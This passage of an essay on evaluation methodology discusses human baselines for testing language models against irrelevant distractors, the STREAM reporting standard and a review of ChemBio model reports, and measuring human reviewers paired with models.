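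Another commenter preferred "we expect most humans would ignore them". This may be the best wording for the cat fact, since it answers a question readers will ask and presents the answer as a guess. Citing related experiments would have been even better, though not all of them support the paper. Webson and colleagues found that people did well after irrelevant remarks, but so did the models they tested in 2023.

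A paper can imply a comparison with people without stating one. The title *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* is funny because readers assume that cats wouldn't confuse them. Shi and colleagues wrote of "fundamental weaknesses" in models, which could mean weaknesses relative to a perfect solver or to a person. Omitting human test-takers is reasonable if a paper makes clear that it is comparing models with a perfect solver, because only a comparison with people requires human data.

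### What each claim requires

The table applies this to four claims that a robustness study might make.

| Claim | Human evidence needed | Right comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails under this input | Readers who confirm that the correct answer hasn't changed | The same model on the clean questions, with equally many attempts |
| The model is less robust than people | A matched human baseline, using distractors that researchers didn't choose only because they mislead models | A group named in advance whose members can usually solve the clean questions |
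| The model does not reason | A matched human baseline and an analysis of how people and the model reach wrong answers | People who clearly can reason about such problems |
| The model is safe to replace a worker | Workers' errors on real tasks, with their usual tools and checks, and how often those errors coincide | The people who do the job now |

The claim that a model doesn't reason is the hardest to support. The usual argument is that anything able to reason would ignore the irrelevant text, so a model that didn't ignore it can't reason. Human data can refute the first premise, because adults can reason and Joey's extra prices still misled many of them.

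Human data can't prove that reasoning requires the ability to ignore irrelevant facts. If every adult ignored the cat fact, this would show only that people are good at ignoring it. A person with poor eyesight may misread a question and still reason well about what they thought it said. To support the claim, researchers would need to examine how the wrong answers arose, and even then their conclusion would depend heavily on what they meant by reasoning.

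For the claim that a model can replace a worker, the fair comparison is between a clerk with the usual checks and a model with whatever will replace those checks. One commenter thought it would be a fallacy to reject a model for a weakness that the previous employees shared. But another said that anyone relying on an average person would surround them with safeguards, which people have developed over hundreds of years.

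Matching the worker's error rate on ordinary documents still wouldn't make the model safe. Its errors may coincide more often than the worker's, and someone may be searching for text that causes them. The study would also need to test deliberate attacks and measure how much damage they could do, as well as whether the worker would have fallen for them.

### What reporting standards ask

*STREAM (ChemBio)* takes a version of the middle position, but asks researchers who leave out human test-takers to explain why. A developer who reports a human baseline must at least give the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, the time allowed and the resources available. For full credit, the developer must also describe how it recruited and motivated the participants, how uncertain the scores are and how long a typical question took.

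Under the standard, a developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as a threshold set by experts. The two main kinds of acceptable reason are that a baseline is infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or that it is uninformative, for example because the task is trivially easy for people. To get full credit, the developer must include supporting details, such as a rough cost estimate or the sources that influenced the decision.

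STREAM doesn't cover distraction tests, but its rules can still be applied to the cat paper. If Rajeev and colleagues had written that ignoring the triggers is trivially easy for people, they would probably have met the minimum requirement, but they would have needed a source to earn full credit. Whether it is easy for people is the point in dispute, however. The requirement for another comparison would be easier to meet, since every robustness test can compare the model's results with its own results on the clean questions.

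The standard warns that participants who don't try hard make the human baseline too low, which in a biological evaluation may make the model look more dangerous than it is. In a robustness study, the same problem would make the model look more dependable than it is, which could encourage someone to use it where they shouldn't.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM, a standard they had helped to write, to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers publish such reports about the testing of new models. All three came out in spring 2025, before STREAM, so they show what developers already reported but not whether developers would follow the standard.

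Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report and seven by none. The counts were lower for individual tests, and the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test reached 11 of 23 in the Claude Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks test-takers to solve problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for it, but Google DeepMind did not.

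Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader would have seen a moderate improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

Their corrected chart also has a flaw, which they disclose. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct option, while the model had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it picked one option and 44% when it had to find all the correct ones, and the older o1 scored 59% and 35%, although the two versions also had slightly different questions. If the harder format lowers people's scores by about as much, the experts' score is 15 to 24 points too low for a fair comparison. A human score copied from another study can therefore mislead readers even when it measures the relevant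 group and skill.

### Testing people and models together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to the usual comparison for a different reason. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that comparing a person alone with a model alone steers developers towards replacing people, and that researchers should measure what the two achieve together. They would keep tests of models alone for basic screening, use cheaper substitutes for human-AI team tests during development, and reserve studies with real participants mainly for systems close to release.

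They don't discuss distractors, but their proposal has clear consequences for distraction tests. If a person reviews the model's answers before anyone uses them, what matters is whether the reviewer catches the distracted ones. Let m be the model's error rate, a the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts, and r the share of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If the reviewer finds the right answer whenever they reject a wrong one, then

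error rate of the pair = m × a + (1 − m) × r.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 60% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones. R1's reported error rates are 1.5% on questions without triggers and 4.5% on questions with them. If this reviewer checked R1's answers, those rates would become 1.9% and 3.7%, and the distraction effect would fall from 3 percentage points to 1.8. But the error rate on questions without triggers would be slightly higher than R1's alone, so adding a reviewer doesn't always improve accuracy.

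The distractor may also affect the reviewer. Someone who sees a remark about cats may check the answer more carefully, but they would get no such warning if the remark were on page 30 of a contract that only the model had read. The hint of 175 could be worse, because a reviewer who has read it may find an answer of 175 more convincing. If people and models tend to fall for the same distractors, a human reviewer will help least on the inputs where the model is most likely to be wrong.

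Kulveit and colleagues sketch a first study in software engineering with four conditions: a person alone, a model alone, the two working at the same time, and the two working separately on the same task. Running each condition with clean and altered questions would turn this into a distraction test. The people working alone, one group with clean questions and one with altered questions, would provide a matched human baseline, so the proposal would add to such a baseline rather than replace it. Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure how often people accept or override the model's suggestions, and how often they are right to do so, which would provide estimates of a and r.

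Such a study would have to be large, because wrong answers are rare. At an error rate of 4.5%, reviewers would have only 45 wrong answers to catch in 1,000 altered questions. Researchers could choose questions the model is known to get wrong, but reviewers who keep finding mistakes will probably trust the model less than they would at work.

To save money, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI models trained to imitate people for early tests. They warn that current versions probably underrepresent human biases and tiredness, and they advise against replacing real participants with them. This limitation is especially serious for distraction tests, because a simulated reviewer built from a language model might be misled by the same sentence as the model it was checking. Researchers would then conclude that people can't catch an error that most people would have noticed.
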